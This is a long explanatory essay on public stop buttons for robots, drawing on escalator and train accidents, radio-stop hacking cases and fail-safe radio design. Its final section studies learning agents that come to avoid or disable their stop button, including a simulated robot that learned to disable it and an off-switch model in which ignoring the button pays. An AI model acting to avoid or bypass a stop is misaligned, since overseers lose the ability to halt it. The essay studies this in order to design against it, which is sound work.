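Pranksters may also treat stop buttons differently from fire alarms. A stopped tray cart is less of a spectacle than the flashing lights and crowd that a fire alarm brought. But fire engines took minutes to arrive, while a robot stops immediately in front of the person who pressed the button, and children in particular may want to see it happen again.

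## The record of stop controls on escalators and trains

Escalators and trains already let bystanders stop a moving machine, so they are a closer comparison for a public robot stop than fire alarms are. In the best-documented recent case, a man lay trapped near a working stop button, and nobody pressed it for more than twenty minutes.

### Twenty-two minutes at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, 40-year-old Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a down escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps pulled in his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. 머니투데이's *에스컬레이터에 옷 끼여 질식사…행인 10여명, 보고도 지나쳤다* (2026), a South Korean news report based on NBC's coverage, says one man pulled at his legs, gave up and left, and about ten more people then walked past. Perez, citing the Boston Globe, says two people pulled at him briefly and riders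 passed on the adjacent staircase.

The first emergency call came about 18 minutes after McCluskey fell. Four minutes later, at 5:21, an employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, pressed the stop button. McCluskey had no pulse when rescuers reached him. They revived him, but he went into a coma and died ten days later. The county district attorney opened an investigation, which was still under way when the trade magazine Elevator World published *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*.

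The escalator stopped when the employee pressed the button, so the button worked, but nobody had pressed it sooner. At least one person pulled at McCluskey and a passer-by phoned for help, yet neither used the button. Like the restaurant staff in Cupertino, people who wanted to help tried first with their hands. They may not have known about the button or may not have thought of it, and a transit authority can do more about either of those than about indifference. McCluskey's mother said that nobody had cared about her son, and that may be true of some who walked past. Others may have thought a man lying in a station at that hour was drunk or asleep, much as students in the smoke experiment thought the smoke was steam.

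An escalator specialist with 40 years' experience blamed the MBTA for taking 22 minutes to respond. The MBTA answered that any passenger can stop an escalator with the red buttons at the top and bottom. This is true, but no passenger is responsible for pressing them, so staff still have to watch the escalator, especially when few passengers are around.

### The second accident

After video of the accident became public in May, the MBTA began a publicity campaign. According to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*, an automated news summary, screens in stations showed riders where the buttons are and told them to press one and call 911 in an emergency. In June the fire department in neighbouring Cambridge gave similar advice in the city's *Escalator Safety* (2026), which also tells riders to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator. Riders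 who do this won't have to search for a button later, but few are likely to do it on every ride when such accidents are so rare.

On 31 July a woman fell on the same escalator at Davis, and her clothing caught in the machinery. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the stop button. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that the woman hurt her hand and that the MBTA praised the rider who pressed the button.

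Two accidents can't show that the campaign worked. If it had no effect, and someone pressed the stop button quickly in only one of them, that would be the later accident half the time by chance alone.

The accidents also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the campaign. In July the person who pressed the button was riding just ahead of the woman and could have seen or heard her fall. Most of the people who passed McCluskey found him already on the ground. The rider in July may also have learned about the button from news of McCluskey's death rather than from the MBTA's screens. The February accident is unlikely to be typical of those before the campaign, because accidents seldom make the news when someone presses the button at once and nobody is badly hurt.

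A proper test would need many more accidents. If riders pressed the stop button quickly in half of accidents without publicity and in 80 percent with it, researchers would need about 40 accidents of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The MBTA could learn something much sooner by showing the notices at only some stations and asking passengers on their way out where the stop button was. This would measure whether people know where the button is, but not whether they would press it. In the meantime, the notices cost little and could plausibly help, so they are worth keeping.

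### Washington's unpublicised buttons

Officials at Washington's transit authority had avoided drawing attention to the escalator stop buttons because they feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall, according to a March 1989 Washington Post article cited by Perez. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

Prank stops did endanger riders, but hiding the stop button probably hinders rescuers more than pranksters, because a rescuer has only a few seconds to find it and a prankster can keep looking.

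McCluskey died in much the same way 37 years later, although the stop button nearby was marked. Marking a button is not enough if people don't look for one.

### Why a sudden stop throws riders

When an escalator stops, riders' feet stop with the steps while their bodies keep moving. On a down escalator, this pitches them forward down the stairs. The Post article describes a "glide stop" for non-emergencies, which brings the steps to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres), while the emergency stop acts immediately.

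If an escalator moving at speed $v$ slows steadily over a distance $d$, its deceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The table compares the two kinds of stop from half a metre per second, with an assumed stopping distance of 20 centimetres for the emergency stop. The last row gives the angle of tilt at which a stationary floor would unbalance a standing person about as much.

| | Glide stop | Emergency stop |
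|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.5 m | 0.2 m |
| Time | 6 s | 0.8 s |
| Deceleration | 0.08 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Equivalent tilt | 0.5° | 3.6° |

An alert adult holding the handrail can easily cope with a sudden tilt of 3.6 degrees, but someone walking down with a suitcase in each hand might not.

The glide stop is worse for a person whose clothes or fingers are caught, because the steps move another 1.3 metres past them. That distance could decide whether they lose a finger if someone presses the button at once, but it would have made almost no difference after 22 minutes. The button triggers the same stop in every case, so it makes sense for the emergency stop to favour the trapped person and brake as hard as the other riders can safely tolerate. A driverless shuttle with standing passengers has the same conflict, unlike a robot that carries only parcels.

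Open access also makes it hard to establish who caused a fall. Perez notes that when anyone can stop a machine, it may be impossible to tell afterwards who did. He cites a 1997 case in which a Maryland court refused to presume that the department store Saks was at fault. If a robot recorded each press of its stop button, an injured person could at least find out whether somebody pressed it or the machine failed.

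### Why a train may keep moving

British railways have had to provide some form of passenger alarm since 1868. The law that year required an "efficient means of communication" between passengers and the crew, rather than a way for passengers to stop the train. By 1933 the handle was labelled "to stop train pull handle". Regulations from 1997 again describe a way to communicate, with someone in a position to take appropriate action. The current European standard lets the driver keep the train moving or stop it somewhere safe.

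On the two types of London Underground train in the accidents below, pulling the alarm applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise it alerts the driver, and the train carries on to the next station. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains that an emergency on a train is best dealt with in a station, where staff and firefighters can reach the passengers and the passengers can walk away. In a tunnel, passengers could step into the gap beside the wall and touch a live rail. The trains have no emergency door release for the same reason.

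A stopped train also holds up others. After the Clapham Common accident in 2023, a following train carrying 500 to 600 people stood without power for about forty minutes. A control that stops every robot in a building could likewise leave some in bad places, such as a doorway or a lift.

Letting the train continue gives the driver time to check the alarm before stopping. That delay is reasonable because a driver is already in the cab and stopping in a tunnel can be more dangerous than continuing. Neither reason applies to a delivery robot, which has no driver and can stop almost anywhere.

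### Holland Park and Clapham Common

On 25 August 2013 smoke, almost certainly from a faulty motor, entered a crowded Central line train at Holland Park station. The train had moved about five metres when a passenger pulled the alarm. It stopped with part of the front carriage in the tunnel and the rest at the platform. Passengers set off seven alarms in total over almost three minutes.

The driver spoke to one carriage over the intercom. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight". He also saw someone on the platform wrenching at the doors and thought that person was trying to join in. He told the controller that he was going to investigate and left the cab without making an announcement to the whole train. One passenger began to fear that something had happened to the driver.

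The first person climbed out between two carriages about 100 seconds after the train stopped. About 13 people, including children, got out, most by climbing over the safety barriers between carriages. Staff opened the first set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the others about a minute later. The train was not on fire, and nobody reported an injury.

RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) describes nearly the same thing happening on a larger scale on 5 May 2023. Smoke, probably from debris heating up on part of the braking system, entered a Northern line train as it left the station. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped with two of its six carriages in the tunnel. About 100 of the estimated 500 passengers climbed out, many through windows broken by passengers or people on the platform. A few reported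 minor injuries. The platform was only 3.7 metres wide, with a track on each side, and people could have fallen onto the far track if another train hadn't happened to be standing there.

This driver also used the intercom, couldn't make out what people were saying, and concluded that the smell was harmless "brake dust". Meanwhile, the driver was calling the controller, who was busy with another incident and didn't answer. Passengers heard no announcement from the driver for about four and a half minutes.

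A station assistant on the platform could have opened the doors from outside. The rules allowed this in an emergency, but the assistant seems not to have known that and repeatedly radioed a manager for permission. The manager was closing the station gates and didn't hear most of what the assistant said.

In both cases the alarm worked mechanically. London Underground later tested the alarm and loudspeakers on the Clapham Common train and found that they worked. RAIB concluded that passengers became increasingly frightened because the doors stayed shut and they could see little or no response from staff. Smoke alone doesn't seem to explain the fear. At South Kensington station in November 2013, a train produced heavier smoke than at Holland Park and staff evacuated the station, but passengers reportedly stayed calm. This is only one comparison, and those passengers may not have been shut in.

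After the Holland Park incident, London Underground built a training exercise around it. It dropped the exercise in 2016, when it cut drivers' annual refresher course from four days to one. The Clapham Common driver trained in 2019 and had never heard of Holland Park. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the rail regulator in April 2025, still listed the Clapham Common recommendations on staff training and risk assessment as open.

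### Telling people that the stop has worked

A person who presses a robot's stop button can usually see the robot halt. This seemed an advantage over the fire alarm, but the two evacuations show that it may not be enough. The passengers knew the train had stopped but didn't know whether anyone had understood the danger or was coming to let them out.

When someone pulled the alarm handle on the Clapham Common train, a sign reading "Driver Aware" lit up, and another sign invited the passenger to speak once the driver answered. The first sign lit up whether or not the driver had understood the problem. People farther along the carriage might not have seen it, and it did not indicate what would happen next. After Holland Park, RAIB had recommended a design review of the alarm system on the older type of train involved there. London Underground carried out the review and proposed no changes, according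 to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*.

Any message has to come quickly. London Underground's guidance gave drivers 30 seconds to start explaining an unplanned stop between stations. An announcement within that time would have reached passengers before they began climbing out, which happened after about 100 seconds at Holland Park and a little over 140 at Clapham Common. A recording could have played automatically while the driver was busy. Nobody has tested whether this would have kept people on board, but RAIB cites research suggesting that fear in a dense crowd can keep growing until a credible source explains what is happening. The recording would have to be truthful, because telling people to stay calm inside a burning train could kill them. It could safely say that the passenger alarm had stopped the train and was alerting the driver.

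A robot needs a similar signal, visible from every side and from several metres away. One light could show that the robot has received the command, and a second could come on only when its sensors confirm that it has stopped. A single light that came on as soon as someone pressed the button would falsely reassure people if the brakes failed. A short message should then explain that the robot will stay still and, if staff are on their way, that help is coming.

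These signals matter most when people can't judge the result by watching. A humanoid may take another step after the button is pressed and then lower itself to the floor, and someone who thinks the stop has failed may grab it. A person using a wall button may not see the robot at all. If the machine was already standing still, as the Cruise taxi was before it dragged the woman, pressing the button changes nothing visible, and only a signal can show that the machine won't start moving again.

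Some people will press again anyway, as they did at Holland Park. Further presses should leave the robot stopped without each opening a new call for staff to answer. On the train, the later alarms came from other carriages and might have shown the driver how far the smoke had spread, but he was dealing with the first call and then left the cab. Staff looking after a robot would do better with one incident on their screen that shows every button pressed.

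### Malicious alarms and penalties

The train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. That is about one activation every 40 hours, with an average delay of about 19 minutes. The company carries tens of millions of passengers a year, so well under one passenger journey in 100,000 involved a malicious activation.

Railways have long used penalties to discourage misuse. The label on the 1933 alarm handle explained how to stop the train and stated a £5 penalty for misuse. Transport for London's byelaws now impose a fine for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause" and allow people to stop an escalator only in an emergency. Prosecutors can charge people who seriously endanger others under an 1861 criminal law.

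Greater Anglia's figures show that some people pull the alarm despite the penalties, but not how many would pull it without them. A rider who stopped the escalator at Davis because a man on the ground might be hurt would have had reasonable cause, even if the man had turned out to be asleep. Riders can't learn this from a warning that mentions only a penalty, so the sign beside a robot's button should make clear that people won't be penalized for honest mistakes.

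## Stops sent by radio or network, and how they fail

A stop button on a wall can't be wired to a robot that moves around, so it has to signal the robot by radio. A radio stop can also help when the robot has its own button, because people won't want to reach past flailing arms to press it. But radio messages can get lost, and someone far out of sight may be able to forge or block them.

### A robot that kept driving

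*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two trash barrels on wheels that researchers drove around public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn in the summers of 2022 and 2023. Passers-by assumed the robots were autonomous, but two hidden operators steered them over Wi-Fi. An operator had to hold down a gamepad button to keep a robot moving, and releasing the button stopped it. The team used this control instead of a physical stop button, which they thought made little sense on a mobile robot.

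In early tests, letting go sometimes failed to stop the robot. If the robot went out of range just before the stop command arrived, its motor control board kept carrying out the last command it had received, and the operators had no way to reach it. The researchers solved this by adding a watchdog timer to the board, so that the board shut down the motors after one second without a command. The operators' equipment therefore had to keep sending commands, even if only to tell the robot to stand still.

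An operator who faints or drops the gamepad lets go of the button that keeps the robot moving, but letting go stopped this robot only if a message reached it. With the watchdog, the robot stopped whenever messages stopped arriving. Bu and colleagues don't report how often the connection dropped, and their design gave passers-by no way to stop the robot, such as a button on the barrel.

### How a fail-safe radio stop works

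Suppose a wall button contains a small transmitter that sends a heartbeat ten times a second. Each message contains the button's state (pressed or not pressed), a sequence number that goes up by one each time, and an authentication code. The transmitter calculates the code from the rest of the message and a secret key it shares with the robot. The robot's receiver repeats the calculation and rejects any message whose code doesn't match. It also rejects messages with old sequence numbers, so a delayed or recorded "not pressed" can't pass for a new one.

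Every valid "not pressed" message restarts a timer in the receiver. The robot stops if a "pressed" message arrives or if the timer runs out (a timeout). A flat battery, a broken transmitter or a robot that moves out of range therefore causes a stop, just as a cut wire does in a fail-safe circuit. The timer should act directly on the motor circuit, as the watchdog did in New York, because a timer running on the robot's main computer could freeze if that computer froze.

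The transmitter keeps sending "pressed" until someone releases the button. If none of these messages gets through, the robot stops when the timeout expires, so the radio link can delay the stop by no more than the length of the timeout.

### Two missed heartbeats or ten

A short timeout stops the robot sooner but also stops it whenever a few messages happen to go missing. Let $p$ be the chance that any one message is lost and $k$ the number of consecutive losses that stop the robot. At ten heartbeats a second, or 36,000 an hour, independent losses would cause about this many false stops:

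$$N_{\text{independent}} \approx 36{,}000\,(1-p)\,p^k$$

If a machine expects ten messages a second and 1 percent are lost, stopping after two consecutive misses gives 3.6 false stops an hour, and stopping after ten gives one in about 300 billion years. These figures assume that each loss is independent, which is doubtful because radio losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a robot passes behind a lift shaft.

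Suppose instead that the same 1 percent of losses comes in blackouts that last five messages, or half a second, on average. The 360 messages lost each hour then make up 72 blackouts. If each lost message has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, the number of blackouts long enough to stop the robot is

$$N_{\text{bursts}} = 72 \times 0.8^{\,k-1}$$

| | Stop after 2 missed | Stop after 10 missed |
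|---|---|---|
| Longest delay before braking | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Distance covered in that time at 1.67 m/s | 0.3 m | 1.7 m |
| False stops an hour, independent losses | 3.6 | Practically none |
| False stops an hour, losses in bursts | 58 | 10 |

The average loss is the same in the last two rows, so a manufacturer who measures only the average can't predict how often the robot will stop. Someone has to drive the robot along its real route and record how long the blackouts last.

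If staff need 30 seconds to restart the robot, as in the earlier fire alarm comparison, they would spend 29 minutes on restarts for every hour of driving at the two-miss setting, and about five minutes at the ten-miss setting. Reducing false stops to one in a ten-hour day would require a setting of about 31 misses, and the robot would travel more than five metres before reaching that count.

Better radio coverage would help more than a longer timeout. The robot could also start braking after two missed heartbeats but require a reset only after ten. If the heartbeat returned before the tenth miss, the robot would speed up again. It would stop within 1.7 metres of losing contact for good, compared with 3.1 metres if it braked only after ten misses. It would also slow down briefly about 48 times an hour, which might look odd but would need no staff. If someone pressed the button during a blackout,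 the first message to get through would read "pressed" and the robot would stay stopped.

### Poland's open radio stop

Some railways let people stop trains by radio, and strangers have also used these systems. Poland's radio-stop signal triggers the emergency brakes of every train within a few kilometres. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* quotes an expert saying that the radio-stop cannot change signals or routes. The older analogue version has no authentication, and Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim To Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) notes that this had been public knowledge for some time.

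On 29 August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions of Poland. According to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, police had arrested two men over similar signals two days earlier, one of them a serving police officer. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* puts the average delay at 7 minutes. In *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, the head of the rail network operator PKP PLK told Radio Kraków that delays stay short because the dispatcher and driver talk immediately and the train sets off again if there was no real emergency.

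Radio-stop had been misused for years. Poland's Supreme Audit Office counted 1,873 unauthorised signals between 2012 and mid-2017, along with 58 accidents that radio-stop had prevented. That is about 32 unauthorised signals for each accident prevented. If each signal stopped five trains for 7 minutes (the five is a guess), they caused about 19 hours of delays per accident prevented. Nobody can be sure that all 58 accidents would have happened without radio-stop, but even if it prevented only half as many, it seems well worth keeping.

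PKP PLK said in 2023 that the false stops put no passengers in danger. In April 2025, the Polish security agency, ABW, caught a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. ABW (2025) said he had risked a large-scale disaster. The operator had reason to play down the danger, and the agency had reason to make its arrest sound important. But the evacuation at Clapham Common suggests that stopping a full train in an awkward place can be dangerous.

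Fixing the system has been slow. In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could use a harder-to-imitate signal (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The old system will stay until a digital network replaces it, and the ministry could not say when that would be. The current project covers about 13,800 kilometres of line. In February 2026, PKP PLK announced new digital sections that would bring the total in operation to about 1,500 kilometres (*Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce*, 2026). The network operator and every train company have to change their equipment, at a total cost of about 200 million złoty, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*.

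### American brakes and a Taiwanese alarm

Freight trains in the United States carry a device on the last car that lets the driver apply the brakes from the rear by radio. In July 2025 CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, warned that an attacker could also send these commands. Its *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* explains that the protocol relies on a checksum, which can detect a garbled message but can't prove who sent it. A forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no attacks, and an attacker would have to be within radio range. The railway association was working on replacement equipment, though SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that the industry had known of the problem for 20 years.

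Brake failure is a risk for robots as well. A stop command should start one fixed braking sequence, and sending the command again should have no further effect.

Taiwan's high-speed railway did check who was sending alarms. On the night of 5 April 2026, a university student at home in Taichung sent a false alarm to the control centre in another city, and the centre told four trains to stop, according to Taipei Times (2026). Service resumed after 20 minutes. In a statement that Taipei Times reported earlier, the railway company mentioned three trains and described the alarm as coming from a maintenance worker's radio. A legislator said the student had got past seven layers of verification. The system's encryption keys had reportedly not changed in 19 years (Domino Theory, *Taiwan High Speed Rail Breach Reveals Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities*).

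Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted the student on 7 October. His lawyer has reportedly called the transmission an accident. Authentication works only while the keys are secret, so the owner of a robot fleet must be able to replace them and must actually do so.

### Attacks that cancel a stop

An attacker who can cancel a real stop is much more dangerous than one who can cause a false one. Researchers showed in 2019 that attackers could cancel stops sent from the handheld radio controls for cranes and other heavy machines. *A Security Evaluation of Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* reports serious flaws in equipment from major vendors and at real sites. The security company TrendAI judged the controllers less secure than garage door remotes. Its own summary, *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via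 Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers*, says the team could switch a machine on even after its operator had issued an emergency stop. An attacker could also keep a machine halted indefinitely.

The findings led manufacturers to release the first security updates for such equipment. TrendAI, which sells security products, blames decades-old designs that put safety ahead of security. But an emergency stop has to be secure to be safe, because otherwise an outsider can undo it.

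The 2017 Triton attack targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system's controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the plant down if a process became dangerous. The attackers got into the plant's network and installed software that could rewrite the controllers' instructions, which might have prevented a needed shutdown. But the controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, and an investigation then uncovered the attack. In 2022 the US Justice Department made public its charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute over the attack.

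The controllers had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. A robot's stop logic should accept new software only while someone standing at the robot holds a key turned, and the key should spring back when released.

### Giving the key to the button

An authentication key can be stored in the stop button itself. Anyone who can touch the button can then use it without a key or password of their own, but someone in another city can't. If the machines accepted stop commands without authentication, one person with a transmitter could stop a whole fleet from the next street.

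| Way to stop the robot | What a stranger needs | Misuse from a distance | Robots stopped by one misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button wired into the robot | To reach the robot | None through this button | One |
| Wall button with its own key | To reach the button | Only with a copied key | Those assigned to the button |
| Short-range signal from a phone | A suitable phone, and perhaps an app | Possible with stronger equipment | One or a few |
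| Open radio command | A transmitter | Easy | All within range |

The phone is the least attractive of these for the public. Young children and anyone with a flat battery can't use it, and its short range depends partly on the sender using ordinary equipment. The wired button is the safest from attack, but only people who can get near the robot can use it. Others can use a wall button with its own key. If every button has a different key, a thief who takes one off the wall can misuse only that one, until the owner cancels its key.

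Limiting how many robots one press can stop also limits the damage from misuse. Suppose an employee restarts 20 robots one at a time, taking 30 seconds for each. A false signal that stops all of them keeps the last one idle for ten minutes, and an attacker who repeats the signal every ten minutes can keep the fleet from ever fully recovering. If each robot had to be stopped with its own button, the attacker would have to walk up to every one.

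The rules for restarting should be stricter than those for stopping. A forged stop might delay the robot by half a minute, but a forged "not pressed" message could hide a real press, and a forged reset could start a robot that is standing on someone's hand. Bu and colleagues recommend a script that clears the watchdog's lock and resets the robot. This is convenient for operators in the plaza with the robot, but staff still have to look at a public robot before restarting it.

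Authentication doesn't prevent an attacker from blocking the signal. A robot designed to stop when it loses the signal will halt, while any other robot will keep moving and the remote stop button won't work. Stopping is clearly better for bystanders, although it lets anyone who can disrupt the radio stop the robots. The button on the robot's body works even when the signal is blocked.

### Finding out who stopped it

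Hackaday points out that someone who pulls a passenger brake has to be on the train, while someone sending a radio signal can be anywhere in range and is harder to catch. The man in Wrocław kept doing it for more than a year. In Taiwan, according to Thubron's *A student halted multiple Taiwan bullet trains*, police reportedly reviewed the radio network's logs and camera footage before searching the student's home 23 days after the alarm. The logs would have given the police a place to start, though they can't have been the only reason for the quicker result.

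A robot's log of stop-button presses should also include lost signals and stop commands from its software. The robot should store the log on board, because a log kept only on a server would have a gap whenever the network failed.

The log should also cover stops that the manufacturer causes, so that an owner doesn't need to hire hackers to find out why a machine has stopped. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes 30 trains that would not run after a rival company had serviced them, although nothing was wrong with them. The rival hired hackers, who concluded that the manufacturer may have programmed the trains to stop working when they spent more than ten days at a competitor's workshop.

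### When the controller is somewhere else

Only one of the three programs that controlled the New York robots ran on the robots themselves. Commercial fleets may also run much of their software on distant computers, which can coordinate many machines at once. A button on the robot's body then cuts power to the motors but doesn't stop the remote software, which may keep sending commands or treat the robot as stuck and send another to help.

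The New York team did something similar by hand. When one barrel got stuck on uneven ground, an operator drove the other over to push it free, which kept up the illusion for onlookers that the robots were autonomous. Fleet software that responded to stuck robots the same way could push one that a bystander had just stopped because someone's foot was underneath.

The stopped robot should report that a person pressed the button, and the software should keep other machines away until staff have checked. The report may not arrive, so the other robots also need to detect the stopped one with their own sensors and stay away from it. After a reset, the robot must discard every command sent before the reset.

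Stopping one machine doesn't prevent faulty software from causing the same trouble elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". The article describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) or a company's whole account. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test. OpenAI staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a sensible default for software, but 30 minutes is far too long when a robot has caught someone's scarf.

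A bystander can judge the robot in front of them but not what the same software is doing in other buildings. Staff should therefore decide when to stop the software across the fleet, and pressing the stop button on any robot should alert them. Presses on several robots within a few minutes would be a good reason to pause the whole fleet, though teenagers playing a prank could produce the same pattern.

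When the controller is hosted elsewhere, one network fault can also stop every machine. On 23 June 2026, the digital railway radio failed across Germany and all trains stopped, according to SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026). Engineers took about 90 minutes to fix the fault and found no sign of an attack. Poland is adopting the same kind of network to prevent strangers from sending its radio-stop signal, which brings some of the same risk.

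If a robot that relies on a wall button loses its connection, it should stay where it is, even in a doorway, rather than roll out of the way on its own. It can't distinguish a network fault from a button press that failed to get through. To reduce the chance of getting stuck in a doorway or lift, the robot should check that it has a strong signal before it enters one.

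## Learning machines that can anticipate the stop

A robot that learns from experience may change its behaviour because people keep stopping it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. Such a program can come to avoid a stop button if it earns less reward when people press it, even if it has no fear of being switched off and no idea what a button is.

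### The corner where people press

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes to a customer. The short one passes a busy corner and earns 10 points, while the long one earns 8 because the food arrives later. On three of every ten trips past the corner, someone presses the stop button and staff carry the robot back to base, which earns nothing. The short route averages 7 points, so the robot learns to take the long one.

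A delivery robot that loses reward each time someone presses its stop button may learn to avoid a corner where this happens often. That is a good result if people press because the robot crowds them there, but if teenagers press for fun, customers wait longer for no reason. The robot loses the same reward in both cases. It might also learn to pass the corner faster, or only when nobody is close enough to press, which would make needed stops less likely too.

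In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 1 for carrying in boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half of its trips outside, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

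Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating the robot for each interruption, but the amount has to be right. If the delivery robot's owner credited 10 points for every stopped trip, presses would not affect what it learned. At 12 points, the robot would earn the most by waiting where people press. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can also mislead the robot. If people press mainly when the corner is crowded, the remaining trips make the corner look emptier than it is.

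### Learning as if nobody had pressed

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. When someone presses the stop button, a fixed rule such as "stand still" takes over, and the robot records standing still as the action it took. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the behaviour it learns tends towards what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a robot should therefore not learn to avoid or seek presses.

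Q-learning, a common method, meets this condition. It keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each estimating the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The maximum is the value of the best action available in the new situation, whatever the robot actually does there. Sarsa, a related method, instead uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next.

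Ignoring the discount for later rewards, driving on at the corner is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning values the turn towards the corner at 10, even if people often force the robot to stand still there. Standard Sarsa includes the forced stops in its average, so its value for the turn is lower. Orseau and Armstrong also give a modified version, Safe Sarsa, which estimates values using an action drawn from the robot's own learned behaviour instead of the forced one.

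| Method | Value of turning towards the corner | Route learned |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Short |
| Standard Sarsa | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | Long |
| Safe Sarsa | 10 | Short |

Other training methods also differ in whether they adapt to being overridden. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that methods that judge a whole pattern of behaviour only by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to overrides. A manufacturer therefore needs to know which method trained its robot. Greater capability does not by itself rule out safe interruptibility, because Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of their result even for an idealised learner that no real computer could run.

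### What the guarantee assumes

The Q-learning proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that keeps trying every action in each one forever. These conditions don't hold on a real street. The theory also assumes that the designer has chosen the right reward.

Another assumption is that the chance of a press working starts below 1 and approaches 1 only gradually, because a robot that people always stopped at the corner could never learn what lies beyond it. This conflicts with the purpose of an emergency stop. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to the highest permitted value, the robot would still ignore one press in 100 after 10,000 visits to the corner, which ISO 13850 does not allow. But if people press on only three trips in ten, the robot gets past the corner often enough to learn about it, so the owner can probably let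 every press work.

The software also has to record stops correctly. If the button cuts the power while the software records "drive on", the robot will learn that driving on at this corner often fails, and Q-learning will steer it away from the corner as well. Something similar may explain the result of a simulation in *Enter the Matrix* (2017). The simulated robot also used a table of Q-values, but after interruptions during training it learned to take a detour, disable the button and return to work. The detour lowered its score by only 22 points out of a possible 9,967.

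Even when safe interruptibility works, the robot learns nothing from justified presses. If it is crowding people at the corner, it will keep going there until staff read the log and change the route or the reward.

### When waiting for a person pays

A machine might also calculate in advance whether to leave its stop button working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the button, announce its plan and let the person decide, or switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

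Suppose a robot's planned action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a person who never makes mistakes to decide, only the good actions go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Real people make mistakes. Let $f$ be the share of good actions they wrongly stop and $m$ the share of bad actions they fail to stop. Waiting is then worth

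$$V_{\text{wait}} = 6(1-f) - 4m$$

With $f$ at 0.2 and $m$ at 0.8, this is 4.8 − 3.2 = 1.6. That is less than 2, so the machine gains by ignoring the button.

Missed presses reduce the benefit of waiting, but only wrongful stops can make waiting worse than acting at once. If nobody presses, the robot does what it would have done anyway. With $f$ at zero, waiting would be worth 2.8 even if people still missed 80 percent of the bad actions.

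The owner can therefore weaken the robot's incentive to bypass the button by reducing the loss from false stops. With the fast restart suggested earlier for pranks, a wrongly stopped delivery might still be worth 9 points instead of nothing. Waiting is then worth 2.68 points at the original error rates, so the robot does better by not bypassing the button.

The reward also has to account for the injuries that presses prevent. In the earlier example, with 12 pranks a year and very few needed presses, a reward based only on deliveries would reflect the 12 interruptions but no benefit from the presses.

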